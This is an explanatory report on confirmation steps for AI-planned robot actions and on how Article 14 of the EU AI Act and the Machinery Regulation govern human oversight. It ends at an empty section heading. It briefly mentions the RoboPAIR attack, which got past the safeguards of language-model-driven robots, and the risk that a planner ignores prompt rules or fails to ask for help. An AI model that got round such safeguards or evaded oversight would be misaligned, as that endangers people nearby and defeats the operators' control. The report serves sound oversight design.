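# Human confirmation before AI-driven robots act, and what Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires

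## What a confirmation step is and where it sits between plan and motion

A confirmation step requires a person to approve a robot's planned action before the robot carries it out. The operator is the person who approves, rejects or stops the action. Engineers add confirmation steps to robots whose behaviour nobody programmed in advance. In these robots, an AI system turns an instruction in ordinary language into a sequence of actions, called the plan, which may be sensible, useless or dangerous. The operator can catch mistakes by reading the plan before the robot moves.

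The international standard for robot vocabulary defines a robot as a programmed mechanism with actuators and some autonomy to travel, handle objects or position them. Mahler (2024), in *Smart Robotics in the EU Legal Framework*, quotes that definition and gives the example of a service robot that finds its own way around a hospital. A technician might tell a similar robot, with a wheeled base and one arm, to clear a bench in a hospital store room that holds some boxes, a tray and an open bottle. The instruction does not mention the bottle, but a new colleague given the same order would probably look for the cap or ask what was in it.

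### From the instruction to the motors

The robot receives the order as speech or text. Perception software turns images from cameras and depth sensors into a list of objects with positions. A planner, now often a large language model that also accepts images, then arranges skills the robot already has into a sequence. *ADM-Planner* (2026), a system for wheeled robots with arms, has roughly the skills needed in the store room: navigate, approach, grasp, deliver and verify. Its language model picks the target and the sequence of skills but sends no commands to the motors. Separate controllers work out the path, avoid collisions and control the grip.

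Google DeepMind sells the same division of labour. Parada (2026), in *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots*, describes one model that observes the room and plans the steps, and a second, a vision-language-action model, that converts images and words into motor control. Google DeepMind's *Gemini Robotics ER 2* (2026), the model card for the planning half, lists text as its only output, so at some moment the plan exists as words that a person can read. (The card also tells users to keep the model out of safety-critical work and names healthcare as an example. That probably rules it out for a hospital bench with an open bottle on it, approver or no approver.)

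The layers of a robot's control system run at very different speeds. *Towards Agentic Robots*, a survey by Qin, Wu and colleagues (2026), distinguishes planners that reason about tasks, learned policies that react at the pace of movement, and analytic controllers that, for example, calculate which joint angles put the hand at a given point. In one navigation system it describes, the planner runs twice a second and the learned policy thirty times. In another system, Helix, the upper model updates seven to nine times a second and the lower one two hundred times. Nobody can approve two hundred commands a second, so any approval has to happen at a higher layer.

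A confirmation step also needs a hand-off, at some point in the robot's software, that a person can read. Helix passes down a latent vector, a string of numbers that means nothing to a human reader. Other systems pass down a phrase, a drawn path or a set of waypoints. According to Qin and colleagues, text and paths can be checked but carry less information than latent vectors, which are opaque to monitoring. It is much easier for a builder to choose a readable hand-off at the start than to add one to a finished robot.

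### Where a person can come in

| Stage | In the store room | What the operator could settle |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction | "Clear the bench" | Whether that includes the bottle |
| Perception | Objects, labels, positions | Whether the bottle is open, and what is in it |
| Plan | Drive up, grasp the bottle, carry it to a shelf | The whole sequence, or only the next skill |
| Motion commands | A path for the base and the gripper | The path, if the screen can draw it |
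| Motor control | A rapid stream of joint commands | Nothing in advance; the operator can only stop it |

At the top two stages, the operator mostly answers questions. The answers improve the plan but don't authorise the robot to move. The questions still matter because a plan can read well even when the software is wrong about what is in the room. Qin and colleagues report that perception caused most of the real-robot errors of VoxPoser, an earlier system that generates motion from language. Another system they cite succeeded 65.0% of the time with a simulator's full knowledge of the scene and 22.5% with colour images alone. "Grasp the bottle, place it on the shelf" is a fine plan for a closed bottle. If the bottle is open but the software has recorded it as closed, an operator who sees only those words will approve a plan that spills the contents.

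The builder has to choose whether the operator approves the whole plan once or each skill separately. A single approval takes less time, but the plan can change during execution. *ADM-Planner* commits only the next checked skill, records the result, and discards the remaining steps if the skill fails or the scene changes in a way that affects them. The language model then plans again from the point the robot has reached, so an operator who approved only the original plan has not seen the new one.

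Automatic checks change plans too. In *SHRIMP* (2026), a tool that lets a person inspect, simulate and edit a robot's plan step by step, software checks the plan that the language model has generated. If a step would leave the gripper too far from an object, the software substitutes the position from its own object tracking, and it adds retreating motions to prevent collisions. These repairs are sensible, but the operator should see the plan after they are made. Some details are set even later. In the laboratory robot of *Representation Handoffs for OpenArm-Based Laboratory Mobile Manipulation* (2026), the planner may only call skills from a registered list, and the software fills in the parameters for a particular object just before each skill runs. An operator who approves "pick up the bottle" is therefore approving the intended action before the exact movement has been set.

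The gate belongs in ordinary code between the planner and the controllers, where no command goes out without approval. Qin and colleagues also argue for placing the final check on commands outside the model. They cite RoboPAIR, an attack that broke through the safeguards of three language-model-driven machines in every scenario its developers tried. A line in the prompt telling the model to ask before touching open containers is much weaker, since the model may not follow it. Relying on the model to ask when it is unsure is also much weaker, because a model that is confidently wrong about the bottle will not ask. The ability is still useful, and Parada announces a benchmark that measures, among other things, whether a planning model requests human help when it is uncertain.

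### Stops, switches and remote control

Several older devices also put a human hand on a robot, and people sometimes offer them as if they did the same job.

An emergency stop acts on a machine already in motion. The robot carries on unless someone presses it, whereas a confirmation step keeps the robot still until someone presses approve. Annex III of the EU Machinery Regulation requires an emergency stop to halt the hazardous process as quickly as possible "without creating additional risks", to work in every operating mode, and to back up other safeguards without replacing them.

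A hold-to-run control, or enabling switch, is a button the operator must keep pressed for the robot to move. *Robot stopping functions*, a chapter of a manual from the robot maker ABB, describes a three-position switch that permits motion in the middle position and stops it if the operator lets go or squeezes harder. Both actions stop the robot because, according to a note from the American robot safety standard in *Operation of enabling switches*, tests had shown that people in an emergency may drop what they are holding or clutch it tighter. By holding the switch, the operator consents to motion in general, moment by moment. The switch doesn't show the operator what the robot will do next, so a technician can hold it correctly while the robot lifts the wrong bottle.

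The closest Annex III comes to a confirmation step is a rule about controls that can trigger several different actions. It requires that the action be clearly displayed and, where necessary, confirmed. The idea is the same, although the rule concerns buttons and selectors and predates any widespread use of robots that compose their own plans.

In teleoperation, a person's remote inputs are the robot's motion commands, so there is no machine-generated movement to approve. *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2* (Hansen and Xu, 2026) reports tests of a mixed form, in which the AI model planned and a person moved the robot by remote control.

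Remote assistance is looser, and the term comes from self-driving vehicles. For BSI (2023), the British standards body, remote driving includes steering, braking or accelerating from beyond line of sight, as well as watching the road in order to intervene at once. It defines remote assistance as information or advice that a remote person provides when an event calls for it, excluding driving and immediate safety-critical intervention. AVSC (2023), an industry consortium on automated vehicles, likewise describes remote assistance as guidance without direct control. In the store room, someone at a desk would get a message asking whether the bottle is waste, while the robot went on controlling its own movements. In practice, remote assistance can amount to a confirmation step. Whatever the vendor calls the person's answer, it is an approval if the robot may not touch the bottle until the answer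 arrives and a "no" keeps the arm still.

### In the loop and on the loop

"Human in the loop" has meant several things. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) traces the phrase to three fields: aviation, where the human is there to prevent unintended harm; autonomous weapons, where the human authorises consequential actions; and machine learning, where human responses help train the model. In a confirmation step, a human authorises the robot's action, as with autonomous weapons, usually to prevent unintended harm, as in aviation.

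The most precise definition for design work is causal. In *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, Baum and Laux (2026) call a human "in the loop" if the process cannot produce its output without that human's contribution, and "on the loop" if the process runs by default but the human can prevent or change the result. They compare the first arrangement to a gate and the second to a switch. The person's attentiveness does not affect the classification. Someone whose sign-off is mandatory is in the loop even if signing has become purely routine, and a supervisor who carefully watches every movement is still on the loop if the robot would have moved anyway.

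Suppose the store-room robot displays "moving bottle in 10 seconds" with a cancel button. If the technician has gone to answer the phone, the robot picks up the bottle anyway, whereas a confirmation step would have kept it on the bench until the technician approved the move. On Baum and Laux's account, the two designs give the human different kinds of roles, although an older scale of automation levels that they discuss places them only one level apart.

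The same technician may be in the loop when the robot grasps open containers and on the loop when it drives between shelves, so the claim that "this robot has a human in the loop" is too vague unless it specifies the action. Baum and Laux also warn that a person who clicks "approve" on everything is in the loop but oversees nothing.

### Why physical action is harder to approve

Software agents often ask for approval before they delete a file or send a payment. Mitchell and colleagues stress that such actions can also be costly or irreversible. But a deleted file may be recoverable from a backup, while no backup can undo a spill or an injury to a hand under a robot's gripper.

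The room can also change while the operator reads, for example if a colleague caps the bottle, takes it away or reaches across the bench for a box. Qin and colleagues identify stale information of this sort as a shared weakness of navigation systems that store object locations. One remedy they describe is software that requires a new observation after every robot action that changes the scene, but a colleague's action would not trigger it. *Representation Handoffs for OpenArm-Based Laboratory Mobile Manipulation* describes software that suits this case better because it refreshes the state of the robot and of the world before each skill, whoever moved things. A confirmation step also adds a pause, while developers are trying to eliminate pauses altogether. Hansen and Xu promote their planner as having no "stop-and-think" pauses, since it works out the next step while the robot performs the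 current one.

Stopping is not automatically safe either. If the operator says no or the network drops after the arm has lifted the bottle and begun to tilt it, cutting power might open the gripper, and freezing would leave an open bottle tilted over the floor. The EU Machinery Regulation requires that nothing the machine holds may fall, even when power or communication fails, and that an emergency stop must trigger protective movements where necessary. The robot needs a safe state, a condition it can enter and stay in without endangering anyone. Before the grasp, it can easily reach one by folding its arm and braking its wheels. After the grasp, it may first have to set the bottle down upright. The robot should therefore get approval for handling the bottle before the gripper closes, when waiting only causes a delay.

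The builder also needs other equipment to stop the robot dependably, because the AI model cannot be assumed to keep people safe while the robot waits or moves. Hansen and Xu report that their planner halts a humanoid when someone comes near and resumes work, with no human decision, once the area is clear. Google DeepMind's *Responsibly advancing AI and robotics* adds that stopping for people in this way "is not a guaranteed safety-rated system".

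### The AI Act's roles

The European Union's AI Act assigns duties to organisations by role. The provider is whoever develops an AI system, or has it developed, and markets it or puts it into service under its own name. The deployer is the organisation that uses the system in its work. In the store room, the provider would ordinarily be the robot's manufacturer and the deployer would be the hospital. The technician at the screen is neither, and the Act uses the word "operator" to refer to companies. The strictest product requirements apply to high-risk AI systems, which Article 6 defines by class. One of these requirements is human oversight, which the European Commission's *Article 14* summarises as a duty to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them. An amending regulation, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), postponed the high-risk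 obligations. It entered into force on 27 July 2026.

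## Which robots Article 14 covers, and from when

No robot has to meet Article 14 yet. The article applies only to high-risk AI systems, and the first of those come under it on 2 December 2027. In July 2026 an amendment removed machinery, the legal class that includes most working robots, from the article's direct scope, so the store-room robot will get its oversight rules from machinery law. Surgical robots with AI, some toys and a few robots that protect critical infrastructure are still due to come under Article 14.

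### Two routes to high-risk status

Classification begins with what the provider is selling. The product must contain an AI system, meaning one that infers from its input how to produce its output, so an arm that only repeats a programmed path is unlikely to count. The provider's instructions, advertising and technical documents then fix the system's intended purpose. The European Commission (2026), in *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems*, warns that a disclaimer in the terms of service does not keep a system out of the high-risk class if the rest of the marketing promotes high-risk uses. (Google DeepMind tells users to keep its planning model out of safety-critical work. That would not help a robot maker who built the model into a product and advertised it for such work.)

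The guidelines are a detailed official reading of Article 6, but they are not binding, since only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. The Commission published them on 19 May 2026, before the amendment became law, so they quote a definition that has since changed. Secure Privacy's *EU AI Act High-Risk Classification 2026*, a guide from a compliance vendor, gives the end of 2026 as the planned date for a final version. The European Commission's *Critical Infrastructure* page still linked to them as a draft in September, and they appear to have remained a draft into early December.

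A robot can become high-risk in two ways. The first, under Article 6(1), depends on the EU product safety laws listed in Annex I, which cover machinery, toys, medical devices, vehicles and other goods. The robot's AI must be a safety component of a product covered by one of these laws, or be such a product itself. The law must also require a third-party conformity assessment, in which an independent body checks the product or its manufacture.

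Article 6(2) classifies AI systems as high-risk by their use. Annex III lists these uses in eight areas, from biometrics to the administration of justice. The entry most likely to cover a robot is the one for safety components in critical infrastructure. A reception robot that reads visitors' emotions could also fall under biometrics, and software that assigns jobs to warehouse staff based on their behaviour could fall under employment, even if robots do half the work.

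Article 6(3) lets a provider classify an Annex III system as not high-risk if it poses no significant risk, for example because it performs only a narrow procedural task or a preparatory task. This exemption does not apply to systems that are high-risk through the product route.

### An approve button does not change the class

According to the European Commission, requiring a person to confirm a robot's actions does not affect whether the robot falls within a high-risk use listed in Annex III, because human involvement does not change what the system is for. The law requires human oversight once a system is high-risk. At most, the person's role may help to show that the AI's own task is merely preparatory. The Commission would also assess a split system as a whole, including AI agents whose linked actions together serve a high-risk purpose, so a provider could not avoid the high-risk classification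 by selling the planner and the controllers as separate modules.

The Commission's examples leave more room for argument than its principle does. In one, software predicts outages on a power grid and warns the control centre, where an operator may then switch loads. The Commission does not class this software as high-risk, partly because it does not act by itself. A robot that waits for approval probably doesn't qualify for the same treatment, although its maker could argue that it doesn't act by itself either. Once approved, the robot carries out the action itself, whereas in the grid example a person does. The maker of a robot that only recommends a shutdown and leaves people to carry it out would have a better case.

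The passage on human involvement concerns only Annex III, so a provider on the product route could still argue that a planner's failure endangers nobody because an operator reads every plan first. That argument is weak for the store-room robot, because the operator could approve a plan that looks sensible but rests on a mistake about the bottle.

### Can a planner escape as "automation"?

Under the AI Act, a component is a safety component if it fulfils a safety function, or if its failure or malfunction endangers the health and safety of persons or property. The July amendment, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), kept both halves of that definition. It added that a safety function depends on purpose: the component must be meant to prevent or reduce dangers to people or property. It also put three new paragraphs into Article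 6:

- **1a:** AI used solely for non-safety aspects of user assistance, performance optimisation, service efficiency, automation, convenience or quality control is not a safety component.
- **1b:** Despite 1a, AI whose failure or malfunction would endanger health and safety is a safety component.
- **1c:** A product that needs third-party assessment solely because of other risks, such as radio interference that does not affect health and safety, does not meet the third-party condition.

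Suppose a company sells a planner for the store-room robot and describes it in every document as automation. The planner has no safety function, because its provider never meant it to prevent harm. But if the planner treats an open bottle of solvent as closed and the arm spills the solvent over a colleague, the failure has endangered someone's health, so the planner is a safety component. Paragraph 1a doesn't exempt it, because that paragraph covers only "non-safety related aspects" and 1b overrides it in any case.

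The draft guidelines support this reading, even though they predate the new paragraphs. The European Commission gives the example of AI that makes a household gas appliance burn more efficiently. Improving efficiency is not a safety function, but the AI is a safety component if the appliance's design means that a malfunction could produce carbon monoxide. Another of its examples is a system that chooses which parts of a field to spray with chemicals and fails to account for people nearby. The Commission counts a misclassification that leads to a hazardous control decision as a failure, which describes the bottle error well. However, the Commission requires more than a theoretical possibility of danger.

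The provider's best reply is that if independent equipment stops the robot before it can hurt anyone, a bad plan only wastes time. The gas example also depends on product design, and the Commission expressly takes backup systems into account for critical infrastructure. The reply might work for a robot that moves sealed cartons behind a fence, but it doesn't work in the store room, because a scanner that detects people cannot distinguish solvent from water.

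Robots that can damage only property may also fall outside Article 14. The definition covers danger to property, but 1b mentions only health and safety. A planner that could at worst crush a parcel might therefore fall under 1a, but the amendment does not settle whether the broader definition would still cover it.

### The third-party condition

A safety component makes a robot high-risk only if the product also needs third-party assessment. Many machines with AI planners may fail this condition.

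The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2023), known as the Machinery Regulation, lists in its Annex I the categories of machinery that go through special assessment procedures. This list is separate from the AI Act's Annex I. The two categories that matter most for AI-driven robots are safety components with "self-evolving behaviour" based on machine learning that ensures a safety function, and machines with such systems built in. The regulation defines a safety function as one that serves a protective measure designed to eliminate or reduce a risk. Choosing which bottle to lift is not a safety function, but detecting a person and halting the arm is one if the manufacturer relies on it for protection.

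The store-room robot's status may therefore depend on a part that has nothing to do with planning. With an AI planner and a conventional safety scanner, it could fall outside the high-risk class altogether, even though the planner is a safety component in the AI Act's sense. If the manufacturer replaces the scanner with a learned person-detector, the robot is probably high-risk. (A manufacturer might dispute whether a model that stops learning before sale is "self-evolving" at all.)

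Some product laws let a manufacturer assess its own product if it has applied harmonised standards, which are European technical standards with official recognition. In the European Commission's view, choosing this easier procedure does not change the product's classification. The amendment confirms that a high-risk component does not by itself require the manufacturer to hire an outside body where product law allows self-assessment.

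Without paragraph 1c, a robot might have become high-risk just because its Wi-Fi needed outside assessment for its use of the radio spectrum. Nearly every mobile robot has a radio link, and EU radio equipment law is also on the AI Act's list.

### What the July 2026 amendment did to machinery

The AI Act's requirements, including Article 14, apply directly to high-risk products in Section A of Annex I. Article 2(2) exempts those in Section B from Article 14 and most of the Act's other provisions. The few that still apply to them cover classification, real-world testing, changes to other laws and some final provisions. The rules on regulatory test environments also apply under certain conditions.

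The European Union deleted machinery from Section A and added the Machinery Regulation to Section B. A robot that is high-risk only as machinery is still classified as high-risk, but its maker has no direct obligations under Article 14. *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230*, an analysis by the French occupational risk body EUROGIP, also describes the change as excluding the AI Act's technical obligations.

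The high-risk label still matters because new machinery rules will apply to the systems that carry it. The amendment requires the Commission to adopt delegated acts, which are detailed rules made under powers granted by the legislature. These acts will add requirements to Annex III of the Machinery Regulation for AI systems that Article 6(1) classes as high-risk. They must reflect the AI Act's technical requirements, including human oversight, and its articles on quality management, logs, monitoring after sale and reporting serious incidents. They must apply by 2 August 2028, the day Article 14 would have applied directly to these robots if machinery had stayed in Section A.

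The Northern Ireland Assembly's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, an official explanatory memorandum, presents these changes as still to come. A builder should watch for the Commission's draft, because the final text could arrive late. Parliament and Council have two months to object to a delegated act and can extend that period by two more. If the Commission sent them the text at the start of April 2028 and they used the extension, the wording would not be final until around the deadline, leaving manufacturers almost no time to adapt.

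The amendment also covers the period before machinery standards on AI exist. A high-risk robot that complies with the harmonised standards written for the AI Act is presumed to meet the corresponding machinery requirements. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, lists only one published standard, on quality management, with the rest still in development.

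### What machinery law requires from January 2027

The Machinery Regulation applies from 20 January 2027, well before any of the AI additions do. It already has rules on supervising autonomous machines. CEMA's *The new machinery regulation is published*, a summary from the European farm machinery industry, describes a supervisor who monitors the robot in autonomous mode, receives information and alerts from it, and can stop and restart it.

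Under Annex III of the regulation, the duty covers mobile machines with an autonomous mode where the manufacturer's risk assessment shows a need for supervision. Through the supervisory function, the supervisor may only stop or start the machine from a distance, or move it to a safe position and a safe state. These commands must be available only when the supervisor can see the working area, directly or through something like a camera, and the protective devices are working. The machine must alert the supervisor to dangerous situations, including impending ones. It must not be able to operate when the supervisory function is inactive.

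This puts a person on the loop. A person must decide to start the machine, but that decision covers the machine as a whole, and the rule does not require the robot to show a plan or wait for an answer. The store-room robot is covered because it has a wheeled base, but it could comply and still grasp every bottle without asking. The rule does not cover an arm bolted to a bench, because the arm is not mobile machinery.

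Another part of Annex III applies more directly to AI planners. A control system that has self-evolving behaviour and works with some autonomy must not cause the machine to act beyond its "defined task and movement space". It must also be possible at all times to correct the machine so that it stays safe. The manufacturer of a robot that composes its own plans has to define the task before anyone knows what the plans will be. The rule makes no exception for actions that an operator has approved. If the defined task is moving closed containers, the software should block a plan to carry an open one without showing the operator an approve button.

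The Machinery Regulation excludes machines specially built for research and meant for temporary use in laboratories. It also excludes household appliances for domestic use where EU law on electrical or radio equipment covers them, so it usually doesn't apply to robot vacuum cleaners.

### The dates, and robots already on sale

| Date | What begins |
|---|---|
| 20 January 2027 | The Machinery Regulation, including its rules on supervising autonomous mobile machines |
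| 2 August 2027 | Deadline for delegated acts that may limit AI Act requirements for some products in Section A |
| 2 December 2027 | Article 14 for high-risk uses in Annex III |
| 2 August 2028 | Article 14 for products in Section A of Annex I, and the matching requirements for machinery |
| 2 August 2030 | Final date for older high-risk systems intended for public authorities |

Article 14 will not apply to every robot sold after these dates. Under Article 111(2), a high-risk system already on the market before its date comes under the Act only if its design later changes significantly. The recitals to the European Union's amendment, which explain its purpose, apply this rule to the type and model, so a provider that lawfully sold one unit before the date can go on selling identical units without new certification. A surgical robot launched in July 2028 could stay on sale for years without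 meeting Article 14.

How long that lasts in practice depends on software updates. Robot makers update their models often, and a new planner that widens what the robot can do looks like a significant design change, though the amendment sets no threshold for what counts as significant. Systems intended for public authorities have to comply by August 2030 in any case, which may include robots sold to public hospitals, if the hospital counts as an authority.

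### Five robots

| Robot | Route | Does Article 14 apply directly? | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Store-room robot | Machinery, Section B, if it is high-risk at all | No | Matching machinery rules by 2 August 2028 |
| Surgical robot with AI control | Medical devices, Section A | Yes, unless the Commission limits it | 2 August 2028 |
| Robotaxi | Vehicles, Section B | No | No fixed date for matching vehicle rules |
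| Robot with a safety function in critical infrastructure | Annex III | Yes | 2 December 2027 |
| Toy robot | Toys, Section A | Only if the AI is safety-relevant and the toy meets the third-party condition | 2 August 2028 |

The store-room robot still counts as machinery, not as a medical device, even though it works in a hospital. A medical device must have a medical purpose, and clearing a bench is not one.

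A surgical robot has such a purpose and normally needs an outside body's assessment before sale. If its AI plans or performs part of an operation, a failure endangers the patient, and medical devices remain in Section A. A surgical robot that only reproduces the surgeon's hand movements may contain no AI system, in which case Article 14 does not apply. The requirements for AI-controlled surgical robots could still change, because a new Article 2(13) lets the Commission limit particular AI Act requirements, including Article 14, where a law in Section A already gives equal or better protection. The Commission must specify those cases by 2 August 2027. Many surgical robots are also machines in the ordinary sense, and Article 2(2) has no express rule for a product that falls under both sections. Medical device law probably keeps them under Article 14, since the amendment was aimed at machinery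 and left medical devices in Section A.

The AI that drives the robotaxi is a safety component on any reading. The European Commission puts even lane assistance in that class, because an unexpected turn of the wheel could cause a collision. But the Machinery Regulation excludes motor vehicles under EU type-approval law, and that law is in Section B of the AI Act's list, so Article 14 did not apply directly to the robotaxi before the amendment either. The robotaxi's future oversight rules are also less certain than those for machinery. According to the recitals, vehicle law is expected to incorporate matching requirements "in due course", with no deadline. The amendment lets member states allow road tests of such systems under national frameworks, with a testing plan that the authorities have agreed. The Commission confines Annex III's road traffic entry to managing and operating roads, so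 it does not cover a car that only drives on them.

A critical infrastructure robot is covered only if its AI directly protects the physical integrity of digital infrastructure, road traffic, or water, gas, heating or electricity infrastructure. In the European Commission's reading, the organisation using it must also be one that a member state has identified as critical under the EU directive on critical entities. A robot that patrols a critical operator's substation, detects overheating and trips a breaker would qualify. The Commission gives the example of robots that make fixed patrols of heating plants and can only detect problems, which have no safety function because they cannot intervene.

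That example is hard to reconcile with another part of the draft, which lists detecting dangerous situations as a safety function. A provider of patrol robots should not rely on it too heavily, particularly if the plant depends on the robot's alarms. An operator who buys such a robot and later authorizes it to close valves may take on the provider's duties, because under Article 25 anyone who changes a system's purpose so that it becomes high-risk counts as its provider.

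The breaker-tripping robot is also machinery, but its maker would have a weak argument that Section B exempts it from Article 14. Article 2(2) limits the Act for systems that are high-risk under Article 6(1), whereas this robot is high-risk under Article 6(2) because of its use. However, the amendment explains how to assess a system that falls under both Section A and Annex III, and it has no equivalent provision for Section B.

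Whether Article 14 covers the toy robot depends mostly on what a failure could do. The Commission's example of a harmless system is one that recommends music in a connected toy. A toy robot that steers itself around a toddler could cause harm if it failed. A talking robot perhaps could too, because the Commission counts harm to mental health, such as psychological trauma that seriously interferes with everyday life. EU toy law also states that a manufacturer's option to avoid outside assessment by following harmonised standards should not affect the toy's classification.

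### Does the move leave a gap?

Trade unions object that removing machinery from the AI Act's direct reach leaves a gap in protection for people working beside these machines. The EU legislature answers in the recitals to its amendment that machine makers would otherwise face two overlapping sets of rules, and that the sector needs a simpler framework. ERTICO, a European partnership on intelligent transport, welcomes the wider package as "more proportionate and innovation-friendly" in *Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force*.

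A robot maker would have had to satisfy two overlapping laws on risk assessment, documentation and control of the same arm. But the AI Act already let manufacturers fold its risk and quality management duties into their existing systems, and the amendment's recitals endorse that arrangement. Medical devices and toys stayed in Section A and got a more modest remedy, which limits duplicated requirements one at a time. The recitals refer to the "specific nature" of machinery but do not explain why it needed a broader one.

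The gap in the rules for robot design may turn out to be small. The AI Act's product rules were not going to apply before August 2028 anyway, and the Commission has to ensure protection consistent with the Act. This is a stricter duty than in aviation, where the Commission need only take the Act's requirements "into account". But if the delegated acts are late, Article 14 would not apply in the meantime, and robot makers would have to meet only the general machinery rules. The Machinery Regulation is also a somewhat awkward fit, because it is a law about safe design and construction, while the AI Act protects fundamental rights as well as health and safety.

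The unions have the better argument about the workplace. Article 26 of the AI Act requires organisations that use high-risk systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and requires employers to inform workers and their representatives before using such a system at work. Article 2(2) removes those duties for machinery, and they are not on the list that the delegated acts must reflect. Employers must still follow general workplace safety law. The Machinery Regulation also lets member states add rules to protect workers who use machines, provided these do not lead to modifications that conflict with the regulation, so protection could vary between countries.

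Article 4 of the AI Act requires every organisation that uses AI to support its staff's understanding of it. Read literally, Article 2(2) produces the odder result that the hospital owes this duty to the technician who approves the store-room robot's plans if the robot is not high-risk, but not if it is high-risk as machinery. In the second case, Article 2(2) excludes Article 4 along with the other provisions.

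## What Article 14 asks for, and whether that includes prior approval

Article 14 of the AI Act contains no general rule that a robot must wait for a person's approval before acting. It requires providers to build high-risk systems so that people can understand, monitor, overrule and stop them. For some physical actions, prior approval may be the only way to give people those powers, but lawyers and engineers disagree about how widely this applies. Whether Article 14 requires prior approval directly affects AI-controlled surgical robots and robots that protect critical infrastructure. It will probably affect the store-room robot too, because the machinery rules due by August 2028 must reflect the Act's requirements on human oversight. The July 2026 amendment did not change Article 14, according to the consolidated text on the European Commission's website.

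### The five paragraphs, applied to a machine that moves

Paragraph 1 requires providers to design high-risk systems, including their screens and controls, so that people can "effectively" oversee them while they are in use. A working stop button would still fail that test if it were at the far end of the ward. Leiden University's *Human in the loop* (2026) reports that Melanie Fink, who teaches European law at Leiden and has written a commentary on Article 14, groups its requirements by the overseer's authority, their comprehension of the system, and the environment they work in. Paragraph 1 requires that people be able to oversee the system as a whole and does not mention its individual actions.

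Under paragraph 2, human oversight must aim to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. This covers both intended use and reasonably foreseeable misuse, especially where risks persist after the provider has met the Act's other requirements. Oversight is therefore meant to supplement other safeguards, and a provider shouldn't leave out a sensor because an operator will be watching.

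Paragraph 3 requires oversight to match the system's risks, its autonomy and the context of use. A surgical robot that plans its own cut needs more oversight than one that holds a camera steady. The provider can build the measures into the machine where technically feasible, specify measures for the deployer to carry out, or do both. A confirmation step could thus be a software lock, which is much harder to skip, or a written rule that the surgeon checks each planned cut before pressing start. *Legal Requirements for Human Oversight Within the AI-Act-Proposal* (Griesel and Matschak, 2025) notes that the systems covered by the Commission's early plans were already high-risk, which leaves limited room for light measures.

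Paragraph 4 lists what the people assigned to oversight must be able to do. The right-hand column gives a possible reading of each item for a surgical robot that proposes a cut and then makes it.

| Paragraph 4 | The overseer must be able to | With the surgical robot |
|---|---|---|
| (a) | Understand the system's capacities and limits, monitor it and notice anomalies | Know which tissue the planner tends to misjudge, and see when the camera has lost track |
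| (b) | Remain aware of the tendency to over-rely on its output | Still check the proposed cut after fifty good ones |
| (c) | Interpret the output correctly | Tell from the screen where the blade will go and how deep |
| (d) | Decide not to use the system in a particular situation, or disregard, override or reverse its output | Make this cut by hand, or change the line |
| (e) | Intervene, or stop the system so that it halts in a safe state | Halt the arm with the blade held still or withdrawn, whichever is safer at that point |

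The provider must supply these powers "as appropriate and proportionate", but the list does not oblige anyone to exercise them before each action. Item (e) requires a safe state, so cutting the power may not be enough.

Paragraph 5 is the only paragraph of Article 14 that requires human confirmation before an action. It concerns remote biometric identification, such as recognising a face at a distance. The deployer may not act on an identification until at least two competent people have separately verified and confirmed it. Few robots do this kind of identification, but a security robot that recognises banned visitors and blocks the door presumably would. It would then have to wait for two people to confirm the visitor's identity before blocking the door. The two-person requirement does not apply in law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum where it is disproportionate under EU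 or national law.

### Intervening without deciding each case

Several authors read the article as requiring a person who can step in, but not one who decides every case. Bauer (2026) puts this most bluntly in *Doctrine as a Fixed Point*, where he says the Act requires only that a human be able to override, not that one be present. Bauer, who runs a compliance advisory firm, treats this as a premise and spends little time defending it because his paper is mainly about contract penalties. *Assessing High-Risk AI Systems under the EU AI Act* (2025) turns the article into checks for an assessor, including whether a human operator can take control at any time and whether operators can supervise the system and intervene when necessary.

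This fits the wording of paragraph 4 well. Under Bauer's version, though, a power to override a robot would hardly be "effective" unless someone were near enough, or had a good enough view and connection, to stop a moving arm before it did harm.

Baum and Laux go further and count legal oversight as a role on the loop, like that of a person who watches a fleet of warehouse robots on a dashboard and intervenes when something looks wrong. On their reading, approving each plan does not by itself amount to oversight. The same person may both approve plans and oversee the robots, but Baum and Laux expect these roles to conflict, because someone who helps run a process has less critical distance from it. They suggest that an independent person at another level also review patterns across many decisions.

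The practical lesson is a good one: a provider who installs an approve button and nothing else has not complied with Article 14, because the operator also needs to monitor the robot and stop it after approval. But it is doubtful that the Act excludes approval from the meaning of oversight. Baum and Laux themselves describe their work as a general taxonomy and say they do not aim to explain the Act's own terms. The drafting history also points the other way. As Griesel and Matschak recount, the Commission's 2020 White Paper on AI gave four examples of human oversight:

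- a person reviews and validates the output before it takes effect;
- a person reviews it afterwards and can revise it;
- a person monitors the system live and can intervene or switch it off;
- the designers build in limits, and the system hands over to a person when it reaches one.

The Commission thus treated prior validation as one form of oversight among several.

### Approval according to the risk of the action

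*Runtime Governance for AI Agents* (2026) proposes software that checks each action against a policy before an AI agent takes it, and requires human approval only for actions the policy classes as high-risk. For these, the software pauses, shows a responsible person what led up to the action, waits for a decision and records it. The paper presents this as a direct implementation of Article 14. It also warns that sending every action to a human reviewer would satisfy the letter of the article "while defeating its purpose". But such review may not satisfy even the letter, because the article requires that people can oversee the system "effectively", and a reviewer who faces hundreds of trivial requests an hour is unlikely to do that.

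Nannini, Smith and colleagues (2026), in *AI Agents Under EU Law*, also start from the agent's actions. They argue that what the law requires of an agent depends on the field it works in, the kind of external action it takes and whose rights that action affects. A provider's first task is therefore to make a complete inventory of the agent's actions, data flows and connected systems, and of the people affected. This is a sensible starting point for a robot maker, because the same arm can perform actions as different as grasping a sealed carton and opening a valve.

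The text partly supports varying oversight by action. Paragraph 3 ties oversight to the risks of "the high-risk AI system", which suggests one level of oversight for the whole machine. But paragraph 4(d) refers to "any particular situation", and the context of use can change completely from one action to the next. A provider who varied oversight by action would probably comply, as long as the riskiest actions got the strictest oversight.

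### Oversight in advance

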